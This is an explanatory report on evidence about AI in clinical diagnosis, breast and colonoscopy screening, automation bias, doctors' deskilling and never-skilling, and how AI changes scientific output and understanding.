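A 2026 trial with 70 doctors acted on the suggestion of better instructions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that analysed the case, listed where its analysis differed from the doctor's and criticised each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other answered first. The cases and scoring were the same as in the earlier trial.

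| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did clearly better with the AI than with conventional resources, whichever way they worked with it. The gap between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Neither group outscored the AI alone.

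Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the customised system, but their doctors' greater experience with AI might also explain it. About 39% of them used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The 75% also seems to come from the first answers of doctors who later saw the AI's analysis, rather than from a separate group. Some of these doctors might have improved just by looking at the case again, and no group took a second look without AI.

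The AI's analysis was also less independent when the doctor went first, because its input included the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses reappeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. Doctors may therefore mistake the AI's agreement for independent confirmation.

### Why a good model need not make a better doctor

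In this invented example, a doctor working alone gets 74 of 100 diagnoses right, and an AI system gets 92 of the same 100 right. Their correct diagnoses overlap as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 70 | 4 |
| Doctor wrong | 22 | 4 |

The AI can improve her results only in the 22 cases where it is right and she is wrong, and only if she changes her mind. It can make them worse in the four where she is right and it is wrong. If she accepts three of the 22 correct suggestions and is misled by one of the four wrong ones, she gets 76 cases right. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she gets 92. If she could always tell which of them was right, she would get 96. To do better than the AI, she would need to accept at least 19 of the 22 correct suggestions, even if she were never misled.

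The benefit depends on how well a doctor can tell good advice from bad, and a more accurate model does not give her that ability. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies on AI and clinical reasoning, suggests why judging the advice might be easier in screening. An endoscopist can check a box the AI draws on the screen by looking at the spot it marks. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, and a doctor who could do that reliably would not have needed the advice. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results for both screening and diagnosis.

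### AI against doctors

Both diagnosis trials used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Newer models are more capable and may outscore doctors by a wider margin on cases like these, though a system that already scores around 90% has little room to improve.

These cases leave out much of a doctor's work. Goh and colleagues point out that clinicians had selected and summarised the information beforehand, so someone had already asked the patient the right questions, examined her and decided which findings to include. A real patient may forget a symptom or play it down, and a doctor may notice that she is short of breath even though she says she feels fine. The researchers also excluded simple cases and extremely rare ones. A high score therefore shows that the model reasons well from a good summary, but not that it could produce the summary or that using it would make patients healthier.

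In some narrower tasks, the image gives AI most of the information anyone would need. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software looked for damage to the retina with no specialist checking its result. It detected 87.2% of those with the damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. In breast screening, a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower found that AI alone and AI with one radiologist each did about as well as two radiologists. Her colleague Fredrik Strand told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". In the MASAI trial, however, a radiologist read every mammogram, and Jessie Gommers, first author of its final report, says the trial does not support replacing health professionals.

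In an article reported by epocrates, four authors go further than Strand and argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, or than doctors who control an AI system, at five basic cognitive tasks in medicine. They expect AI to work autonomously in some parts of care by 2030. Two of them have commercial interests, one as chief executive of an AI clinic company and the other as an investor in that company and in OpenAI. Their argument still deserves an answer because it follows from results like the 92% and 76% in the GPT-4 trial, but it is a forecast, and studies of real patients would have to confirm it.

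### When the AI is wrong

The averages in these trials include both cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. To study automation bias, researchers have to look separately at the cases where it was wrong. Good systems rarely make errors, so researchers usually insert them deliberately.

In an experiment that Sánchez calls the clearest of its kind, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They told the radiologists that a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

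| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop overstates the harm compared with working unaided, because correct suggestions had probably raised the figures in the middle column. The conditions were also artificial, since almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than with software in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

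AI can mislead by failing to mark a cancer as well as by marking something wrongly. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Without AI, they typically detected 71% of the cancers that it had failed to mark, but with AI they detected only 39%. This is overreliance in the strict sense, because the readers could find many of these tumours without the software. The study was small, and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors.

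Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez also reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked on six written cases and could consult an LLM. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the LLM's advice on three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others despite their training. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

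Wrong advice from a person can mislead doctors too. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, the doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount. Unlike a colleague, though, an AI system can advise thousands of doctors at the same time.

These experiments used planted errors to test what happens when the AI is wrong. MASAI, a trial in ordinary practice, counted all cases, including any tumours that radiologists overlooked because the software had not marked them. Radiologists using AI still missed fewer cancers in that trial, so the gains outweighed any automation bias. The net result could be worse with less accurate software, or with less experienced radiologists who look at the marks first.

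### Does a human in the loop make AI safe?

A common response to fears about AI errors is to keep a *human in the loop*, someone who reviews the output and can overrule it. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of physicians surveyed by Sermo, a physician network, wanted doctors to keep the final say over AI recommendations. Doctors know their patients and are accountable for the outcome, but they also have a professional stake in keeping the final say.

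A doctor can correct an AI's error only if she notices it and knows better. Experiments on automation bias show that doctors often fail to notice. In the NHS study, readers using AI were less likely to find the tumours it had missed than readers working without it. Bainbridge's 1983 objection that people cannot properly check a machine that outperforms them applies here with some force. Other errors, such as those of a widely used sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases, only become apparent across thousands of patients, so no single doctor can see them.

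Sánchez warns that explanations from the AI, a popular remedy, can raise doctors' trust without helping them tell whether the AI is right. Having doctors form their own view first may work better. MASAI's radiologists read each image before seeing the AI's marks, though they could already see its risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter arrangement from another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without knowing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This kept the radiologists' own readings free of automation bias, and the combination performed better than conventional reading. But it requires two radiologists for every image, so it loses most of MASAI's labour savings.

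Doctors may also overrule the AI when it is right. In the invented example above, a doctor who stuck to her own answer in every disagreement would avoid four errors but make 22. The wrong treatment is just as bad for the patient whether her doctor rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%, so refusing to reconsider would have done more harm than good in these cases.

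This shows that letting doctors overrule an AI can make decisions worse, but it does not settle who should have the final say. The doctors worked from written cases, so they couldn't use anything they might have learned at the bedside, where their disagreement with an AI would be most valuable. A doctor who overrules the system because the patient's notes omit an allergy is correcting its input, which doesn't require her to be the better diagnostician. The case for deferring to the software is much stronger when she overrules it on a hunch about a mammogram, at least where trials have shown that the software performs better.

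The law gives doctors little guidance on whether to follow AI. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. If courts punish one of these mistakes more harshly, doctors will have a reason to avoid it regardless of what is best for the patient.

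Hospitals could find out how well doctors and AI work together by recording each disagreement, the doctor's reasons and what turned out to be wrong with the patient. Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors disagree with or override the AI, though nobody has yet shown that this makes care safer. The rate alone would be hard to interpret, because doctors who never overrule a system may be careless or may have an excellent system. The outcomes would show whether overriding the AI does more good than harm, and for which kinds of decision.

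## Do doctors lose skills when they work with AI?

In a June 2026 survey of US health-care workers, reported by Lenharo, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. To test whether this happens, researchers have to measure how well doctors work without AI after a period of using it, and few have done so. Sánchez searched the literature and found direct evidence in only one study, from Poland. A Norwegian trial, a Japanese study and a small comparison of trainees are also relevant. All four studies concern colonoscopy, where hospitals already count what doctors find.

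### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. The researchers compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to the software.

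Like the earlier trials, they measured the adenoma detection rate.

| Examinations | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, no AI | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, AI on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |
| After the introduction, AI off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

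The middle row is surprising because doctors with AI found adenomas less often than the same doctors had without it a few months earlier. In the terms of this report's first section, B is 28.4, A is 25.3 and W is 22.4, so the skill loss is 6.0 points, the withdrawal loss is 2.9 and the gain from the tool is *minus* 3.1. The drop with AI could be chance once the researchers adjusted for other factors, but randomised trials had led people to expect a clear rise.

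Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit. If working with AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, a trial that compares days with and without AI measures AI against a lowered standard. Someone who saw only the second period in Poland, for example, would report that AI raised the rate from 22.4% to 25.3%. This effect may have inflated the results of some trials, but it can't explain the gain at the US Veterans hospitals, because the comparison hospitals there had not received the devices.

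The other possibility is that something unrelated to AI lowered detection in Poland on all days, whether the software was on or off.

### Caseload, patients and habits

The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The number rose because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study. But the mix of patients may well have changed, which is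 hard to check because the records lack a reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also thinks differences between the patients probably remain after the adjustments. She notes that the study has no data on withdrawal times, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. These would have shown whether doctors were hurrying.

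The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. The centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by 12 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good spell is followed by a more ordinary one. But regression should also have raised the rate at the weakest centres, and the rate fell at all four centres.

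Even if AI did cause the fall, it is doubtful that the doctors lost a skill. Osmani asks whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose one in three months, or whether the doctors had simply changed their habits. A change of habits seems more likely. The doctors performed 648 examinations without AI in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 before, so they can hardly have been out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the software to draw a box may keep waiting when it is off. The distinction matters because a doctor might correct a habit within days of hearing about it, whereas a lost skill takes retraining.

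van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a kinder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot growths may put their attention into exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. That is possible, but the Polish study did not measure where the attention went, and its results contain no sign of a benefit. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about 0.06 per examination in both periods. In a reply printed beside the letter by van de Sande and colleagues, three of the Polish study's researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating, which is a fair label for it.

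### Norway found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) 5 mm or larger.

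| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that AI neither taught the doctors anything lasting nor weakened what they already knew. This result may be compatible with that of the Polish study. The two studies also don't come from rival groups, since Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both.

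One reason is statistical uncertainty. The *odds* of finding a polyp are the number of examinations that find one divided by the number that don't. For the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, the odds after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that range, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. The Polish ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian results therefore make a loss as large as the Polish estimate look unlikely among the trial's own doctors, but any ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 is compatible with both studies. In Norway that would mean a fall to between 23% and 26%, which would be large enough to matter.

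The Norwegian study also ignored growths under 5 mm, while the Polish study counted them. Most of the additional growths that doctors find with AI are very small, so if doctors had become careless about tiny adenomas, the decline would have shown up in the Polish results but not the Norwegian ones. The number of advanced adenomas in the Polish data stayed steady, which fits this explanation, but these growths are so rare that the study could have missed a real decline.

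The studies also differ in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and the trial spread their final examinations over many months. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm might fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Norwegian figures apply to a hospital that has abandoned AI for good, while the Polish figures are closer to what happens during a temporary outage.

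Finally, the experienced Norwegian doctors seem not to have benefited from the software, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to the software's marks are unlikely to do much worse without them.

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the tool and went back to their old level without it, so they suffered a withdrawal loss but no measurable skill loss. Their combined rate did rise from 31.9% before the tool to 36.3% after its removal, but nearly all of that rise came from a change in who did the examinations. Three of the seven doctors, all with below-average starting rates, performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had kept her starting rate, the combined rate would still have risen to 35.8%.

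### Three years in Japan

A third study looks more encouraging. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed detection from 2021 to 2023 at a single centre that put the software in half of its examination rooms. It compared 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, after matching the patients on recorded characteristics. According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. Those who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the software was introduced kept improving in the rooms without it. The others showed no significant change in those rooms.

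*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, overstates the evidence when it calls this study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. Every doctor worked in rooms with and without AI, so there was no group that had never used it. Doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, and nobody knows whether these would have improved more without the software. The editorial notes that developers of the system were on the study team. It also states that the fall in Poland was largest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 had long experience.

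Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found that doctors in the Japanese data had detected 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it. They suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This would harm detection while doctors are using AI, in addition to any loss of skill afterwards.

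Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* responds that the numbers are small and the cancers averaged about 2 cm across. It argues that doctors would be unlikely to miss tumours that large with or without help, so the patients in the two kinds of room probably differed in ways the matching missed. This is plausible, but if hidden differences between patients can nearly double the number of cancers, they can also distort the detection rates behind the reassuring conclusion. The reply accepts that the study cannot settle the question and calls for larger and longer ones.

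Together, the three studies make it unlikely that experienced doctors generally lose skill rapidly and severely, but a modest decline is quite possible.

### People who never learn the skill

Doctors who train with AI may not develop the skills that doctors who trained before it can still use when working without it. The clearest warning comes from programming. Lenharo describes a study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work.

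The task involved a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to the participants. Those with the AI assistant learned less, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and skill formation, notes that they also did not finish significantly faster. Anthropic sells AI assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

Some participants in the assistant group still learned well. The researchers, Shen and Tamkin, checked screen recordings to see how each person had used the AI. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), people who stayed engaged with the problem kept most of the learning, while those who delegated the work lost it. Other trials in the same review fit this pattern. In one with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of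 how widely scores spread), and the gains went mainly to participants who had asked it to explain concepts. In a series with 1,222 participants, unaided performance fell by about 0.4 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

The participants chose how to use AI, and those who asked it for explanations may have been keener learners to begin with. The results therefore don't show that using AI this way is harmless to learning. Only a trial that randomly assigned how participants used AI could separate the effect of asking for explanations from that of being a keener learner. The programmers also took their quiz after a single task, so the results may not apply to several years of medical training.

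Evidence on medical trainees is thinner and more favourable. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six young doctors in Poland, three of whom had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three without. The researchers looked at each doctor's first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI. The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. Those trained with AI also spent about a minute longer on the inspection, though times were missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to look carefully.

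This result is the opposite of never-skilling. But the study included only six doctors, so even with 6,000 patients, one gifted trainee in the AI group or one weak trainee in the other could account for much of the difference. The researchers also did not assign the training at random.

Two randomised trials used AI as a teacher. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes one in which 12 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52 on average, those taught in person by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports the other, in which 45 first-year ultrasound residents in China studied for an hour a day. Residents who used ChatGPT-4o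 and had a weekly session in which a senior doctor reviewed and corrected its answers did better than those who used AI alone or learned by traditional methods.

These results show that AI can help trainees learn when somebody has set it up for teaching, but the benefit may not carry over to a busy ward, where the software is there to get the work done. The colonoscopy results may not carry over to diagnosis with an LLM either. Trainees using detection software still have to steer the camera and inspect the bowel, but they can skip the reasoning if they ask an LLM for a diagnosis, much as the programmers could skip writing the code. Never-skilling therefore seems a greater danger with LLMs than with detection software, although nobody has followed young doctors for long enough to know.

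The problem could also stay hidden for years. An editorial on the Veterans study, which Calafiore summarises, warns that trainees might use the software as a crutch, which would keep them from developing skills and hide that they lack them until they have to work without it.

### Does a lost skill matter if the tool stays?

Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, puts the case for not worrying about lost skills in the Science Media Centre's collection: "who cares if more cancer is identified". Patients have a stake in the result rather than in how much of it the doctor could have achieved alone.

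This argument holds only if doctors do better with the tool than they did before they had it. They did at the Veterans hospitals, but in Poland, if the figures are taken at face value, detection would have stayed three points below the old level even if the software never failed. Buyers therefore need to compare results with those from before the system arrived, because a comparison between days with and without AI can look good while results on both are getting worse.

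Even a tool with clear benefits has to be available and correct. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, raises the possibility of cyber-attacks in the same collection. Tucker's own counterargument is that an unsupervised AI could make its mistakes "at a massive scale". The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes a commentary by Omer Ahmad of University College London, who wants medicine to guard against "the quiet erosion of fundamental skills".

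Supervision is the stronger of these reasons to keep a skill, because it applies even if the system never goes down. Somebody has to notice when an update has made the software worse or when it performs badly on a new group of patients, and they cannot rely on software alone to do so. Detecting a general decline doesn't require every doctor to stay as skilled as before, because a few people could do it by regularly comparing the system's readings with their own unaided ones. But only the doctor in the room can catch an error in a particular patient's case. How much skill each doctor needs therefore depends on how often the software is wrong in ways that a competent doctor would notice.

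How much the loss of a skill matters also depends on the skill. Detection software can mark only what the camera shows. The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, writing in the same exchange of letters as van de Sande and colleagues, point out that current devices don't warn doctors who leave part of the bowel wall unexposed or withdraw the camera too fast. They fear that doctors will look for AI markings instead of polyps. The skill of inspecting the bowel thoroughly is therefore worth keeping even if the software is always on. The ability to spot a 3 mm growth already in the middle of the screen is easier to give up, since the software does this well and most such growths would never become cancer.

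A fall in the adenoma detection rate can mean that doctors overlooked some very small growths or that they examined the bowel less thoroughly. Henry and East argue that a high rate goes with fewer later cancers probably because it reflects careful inspection, more than because each tiny adenoma matters. On that view, the Polish patients lost little if their doctors only overlooked some very small growths, but less thorough examination would be a more serious problem, and the software would not have corrected it.

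van de Sande and colleagues reach a similar position from the optimistic side. They regard a shift in skills as unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Hospitals would have to work out what those abilities are for each tool. For an LLM that suggests diagnoses, they probably include most of clinical reasoning, because checking the suggestions depends on it.

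### The trial that is missing

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. This would deal with changes in season, caseload and patients. But crossover trials work best when the effect of the first period wears off before the second begins, and researchers are trying to find out whether the effect of working with AI does wear off.

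A cleaner design would randomly assign some clinics to use AI for a year or more and others to work without it. All the clinics would then work without AI for several months. The difference between the two groups in that final stage would be the skill loss, since changes that affected every clinic equally would cancel out. Results from the first weeks could reveal a habit that soon wears off, and results several months later could reveal a more lasting loss. The researchers would need to record growths of every size and the time spent on inspection.

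To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 25.4%, the trial would need about 3,400 colonoscopies per group in the final stage, and more in practice because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. The Polish study had 648 colonoscopies after AI was introduced, and the experienced Norwegians performed 1,045 after it was removed. To study never-skilling, researchers would have to randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI, then test them all without it at the end of training and again some years into practice.

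The Veterans study came close to the first of these designs. It would have had the missing comparison if the hospitals that received the devices had switched them off for a few months. The Veterans Health Administration has now bought the software for all its facilities, so there will soon be no comparison group.

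## What happens to research when scientists hand work to AI?

Trials of AI in breast screening could show which readings were right because the researchers later learned which women had cancer. But scientists usually work on questions that nobody can answer yet, so an AI system's mistake may look just like a discovery. There is good evidence that scientists who use AI publish more, but it is much less certain that they also understand more. A lot depends on whether anyone can check the results.

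### AI at each step of the work

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett sort scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. The *Oracle* summarises the literature and suggests hypotheses, the *Surrogate* supplies data in place of human participants or measurements, the *Quant* analyses data too large or complex for people, and the *Arbiter* judges finished papers. Messeri and Crockett were describing ambitions more than established practice. By late 2026 there were examples of AI being used at every step of research, including writing, which has no role of its own in their list.

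Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how AI search changes what scientists read. In February 2023, Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The researchers compared people who reached a large archive of preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review) through Bing with people who reached it through Google. After the launch, Bing users opened books at a 26% higher rate than the comparison would predict and also found newer and less cited papers. The records don't show which Bing users had used the chatbot.

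A recent but unconfirmed case of AI generating *hypotheses* comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of results by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had come up with some of the problems itself, because those problems were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when a magazine asked about this.

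Scientists can now run an experiment without human participants. Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, an interview with Messeri and Crockett, describes how computer scientists used ChatGPT to simulate participants in the Milgram study, in which an authority figure tells people to give a stranger what they believe are painful electric shocks. Of the simulated participants, 75% gave shocks of 300 volts or more, much as humans had done. But the Milgram study is one of the most famous experiments in psychology, so the model may have learned the result from its training text.

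In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used AI in their analysis of how AI affects science. They trained a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers had used AI, based on titles and abstracts. Twelve experts then classified 1,320 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. When checked against the experts' classifications, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed AI papers and wrongly flagged ones.

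Many scientists have an LLM polish their writing, but OpenAI's model produced most of the text of 722 mathematical manuscripts. LLMs have also started to do the work of peer reviewers, the experts who assess a paper before publication. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's results. In her essay, reprinted in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, she writes that it called at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. A chatbot's review can't settle whether a proof is right, so someone would still have to check the review.

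### How a field can produce more and understand less

Messeri and Crockett expect scientists who trust AI in these roles to develop *illusions of understanding*, believing they understand more than they do. The most familiar is the illusion of explanatory depth. A falling barometer predicts a storm quite well, but someone who knows only this doesn't understand storms and couldn't prevent one by forcing the needle up. A scientist whose AI model predicts patients' relapses with 97% accuracy can likewise mistake a good prediction for an explanation.

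Scientists under an illusion of exploratory breadth think they are testing every plausible hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit AI. AI is well suited to questions with large digital datasets, but not to those that require months of conversation with the people of a single village. Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of objectivity, the belief that AI has no point of view or represents every point of view. If ChatGPT simulates a thousand participants in a psychology study, its answers still reflect its training text and its developers' choices, however varied the people researchers ask it to imitate.

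Incentives can spread these problems from individual scientists to a whole field. AI makes some kinds of study faster and cheaper, so the scientists who do them publish more and attract imitators. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to a monoculture in farming, where a single crop gives high yields but one disease can ruin the harvest. Similarly, when social scientists moved their studies online, questionnaires in which people describe themselves became more common than observations of behaviour because they were easier to run on a website. A field can thus publish more every year while fewer people ask the questions that would expose its shared errors, and the rising output makes the loss hard to notice.

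Messeri and Crockett's argument is a prediction. They don't claim that AI has already made a scientific field understand less, and the evidence they cite doesn't show that it has. In some of the experiments, people felt they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it, although they had no basis for this. In others, people mistook access to online explanations for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI overestimated what they knew. There is also evidence that scientists overestimate the depth of their own explanations. Messeri and Crockett see little risk in scientists using AI to write routine emails, or code they could have written themselves with more time. The programmers who learned less with an AI assistant in Anthropic's trial were in a different position, because they were working with a library that was new to them.

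### Instruments that few users understand

Scientists have arguably always relied on tools they could not make themselves. Few biologists could build the machines that read their DNA samples, and few psychologists could derive the formulas in their statistics software, yet hardly anyone thinks they know less than predecessors who lacked these tools. Messeri and Crockett partly agree, writing that the basic illusions are not unique to AI and that scientists who rush to exploit any new tool risk creating a monoculture.

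The objection is right that scientists can use a tool well without understanding it, but somebody must be able to find out when it is wrong. Engineers can explain how a DNA sequencer works, and users can test it on a sample whose sequence they already know. Developers often can't explain why a neural network gave a particular answer, but users can test it on known cases, as Hao and colleagues did with their twelve experts. Biologists can also check AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, by comparing its predictions with shapes they have measured. An AI system that does one narrow, repeatable task is therefore much like any other instrument.

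Asking an LLM what data mean or what to study next isn't comparable to using an instrument such as a sequencer. Scientists who use a sequencer still make those judgements themselves. They can also test the sequencer on a known sample, but there is no such sample for testing a new hypothesis. Messeri and Crockett worry most about AI that scientists treat as a colleague, and there is little in the history of instruments to ease that worry.

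### More papers, and a weaker sign of quality

The first half of their prediction, that scientists will produce more, has strong support. Kusumegi and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They built a detector of LLM use by having GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and comparing the words in the two versions. They counted an author as an LLM user from the first abstract that scored above a threshold, then compared the change in users' output with that of similar authors who had not started using LLMs.

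| Main fields of the archive | Increase, all adopters | Increase, authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| Biology | 52.9% | 89.3% |
| Social sciences, law, humanities | 59.8% | 88.9% |

Among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase was between 23.7% and 46.2%. We would expect this if LLMs save the most work for people who write in a second language. Those scientists have long faced a disadvantage unrelated to their science, and reducing it is a benefit.

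LLMs may not have caused the whole increase. A scientist with several projects near completion has more reason to try an LLM, and she also submits more abstracts in which the detector could find LLM text. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not shown that LLMs caused the increase. Their detector almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit an LLM's text.

Reviewers tend to take polished, complex prose as a rough sign of careful work. Among preprints written without LLMs, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear in a journal or at a conference, but among LLM-assisted preprints, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern.

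This suggests that editors can no longer use the prose to guess which papers are good, just as they are receiving more submissions. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will instead rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would undo some of the benefit to outsiders. The finding doesn't show that LLM-assisted papers are worse on average, and its measure of quality is crude, since a good preprint from early 2024 could easily have still been under review in June.

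### Do scientists study fewer topics?

The main evidence of narrowing is a 2026 *Nature* study by Hao and colleagues. It covers papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Only 310,957 of them (0.75%) used AI, and much of that AI was older machine learning rather than LLMs.

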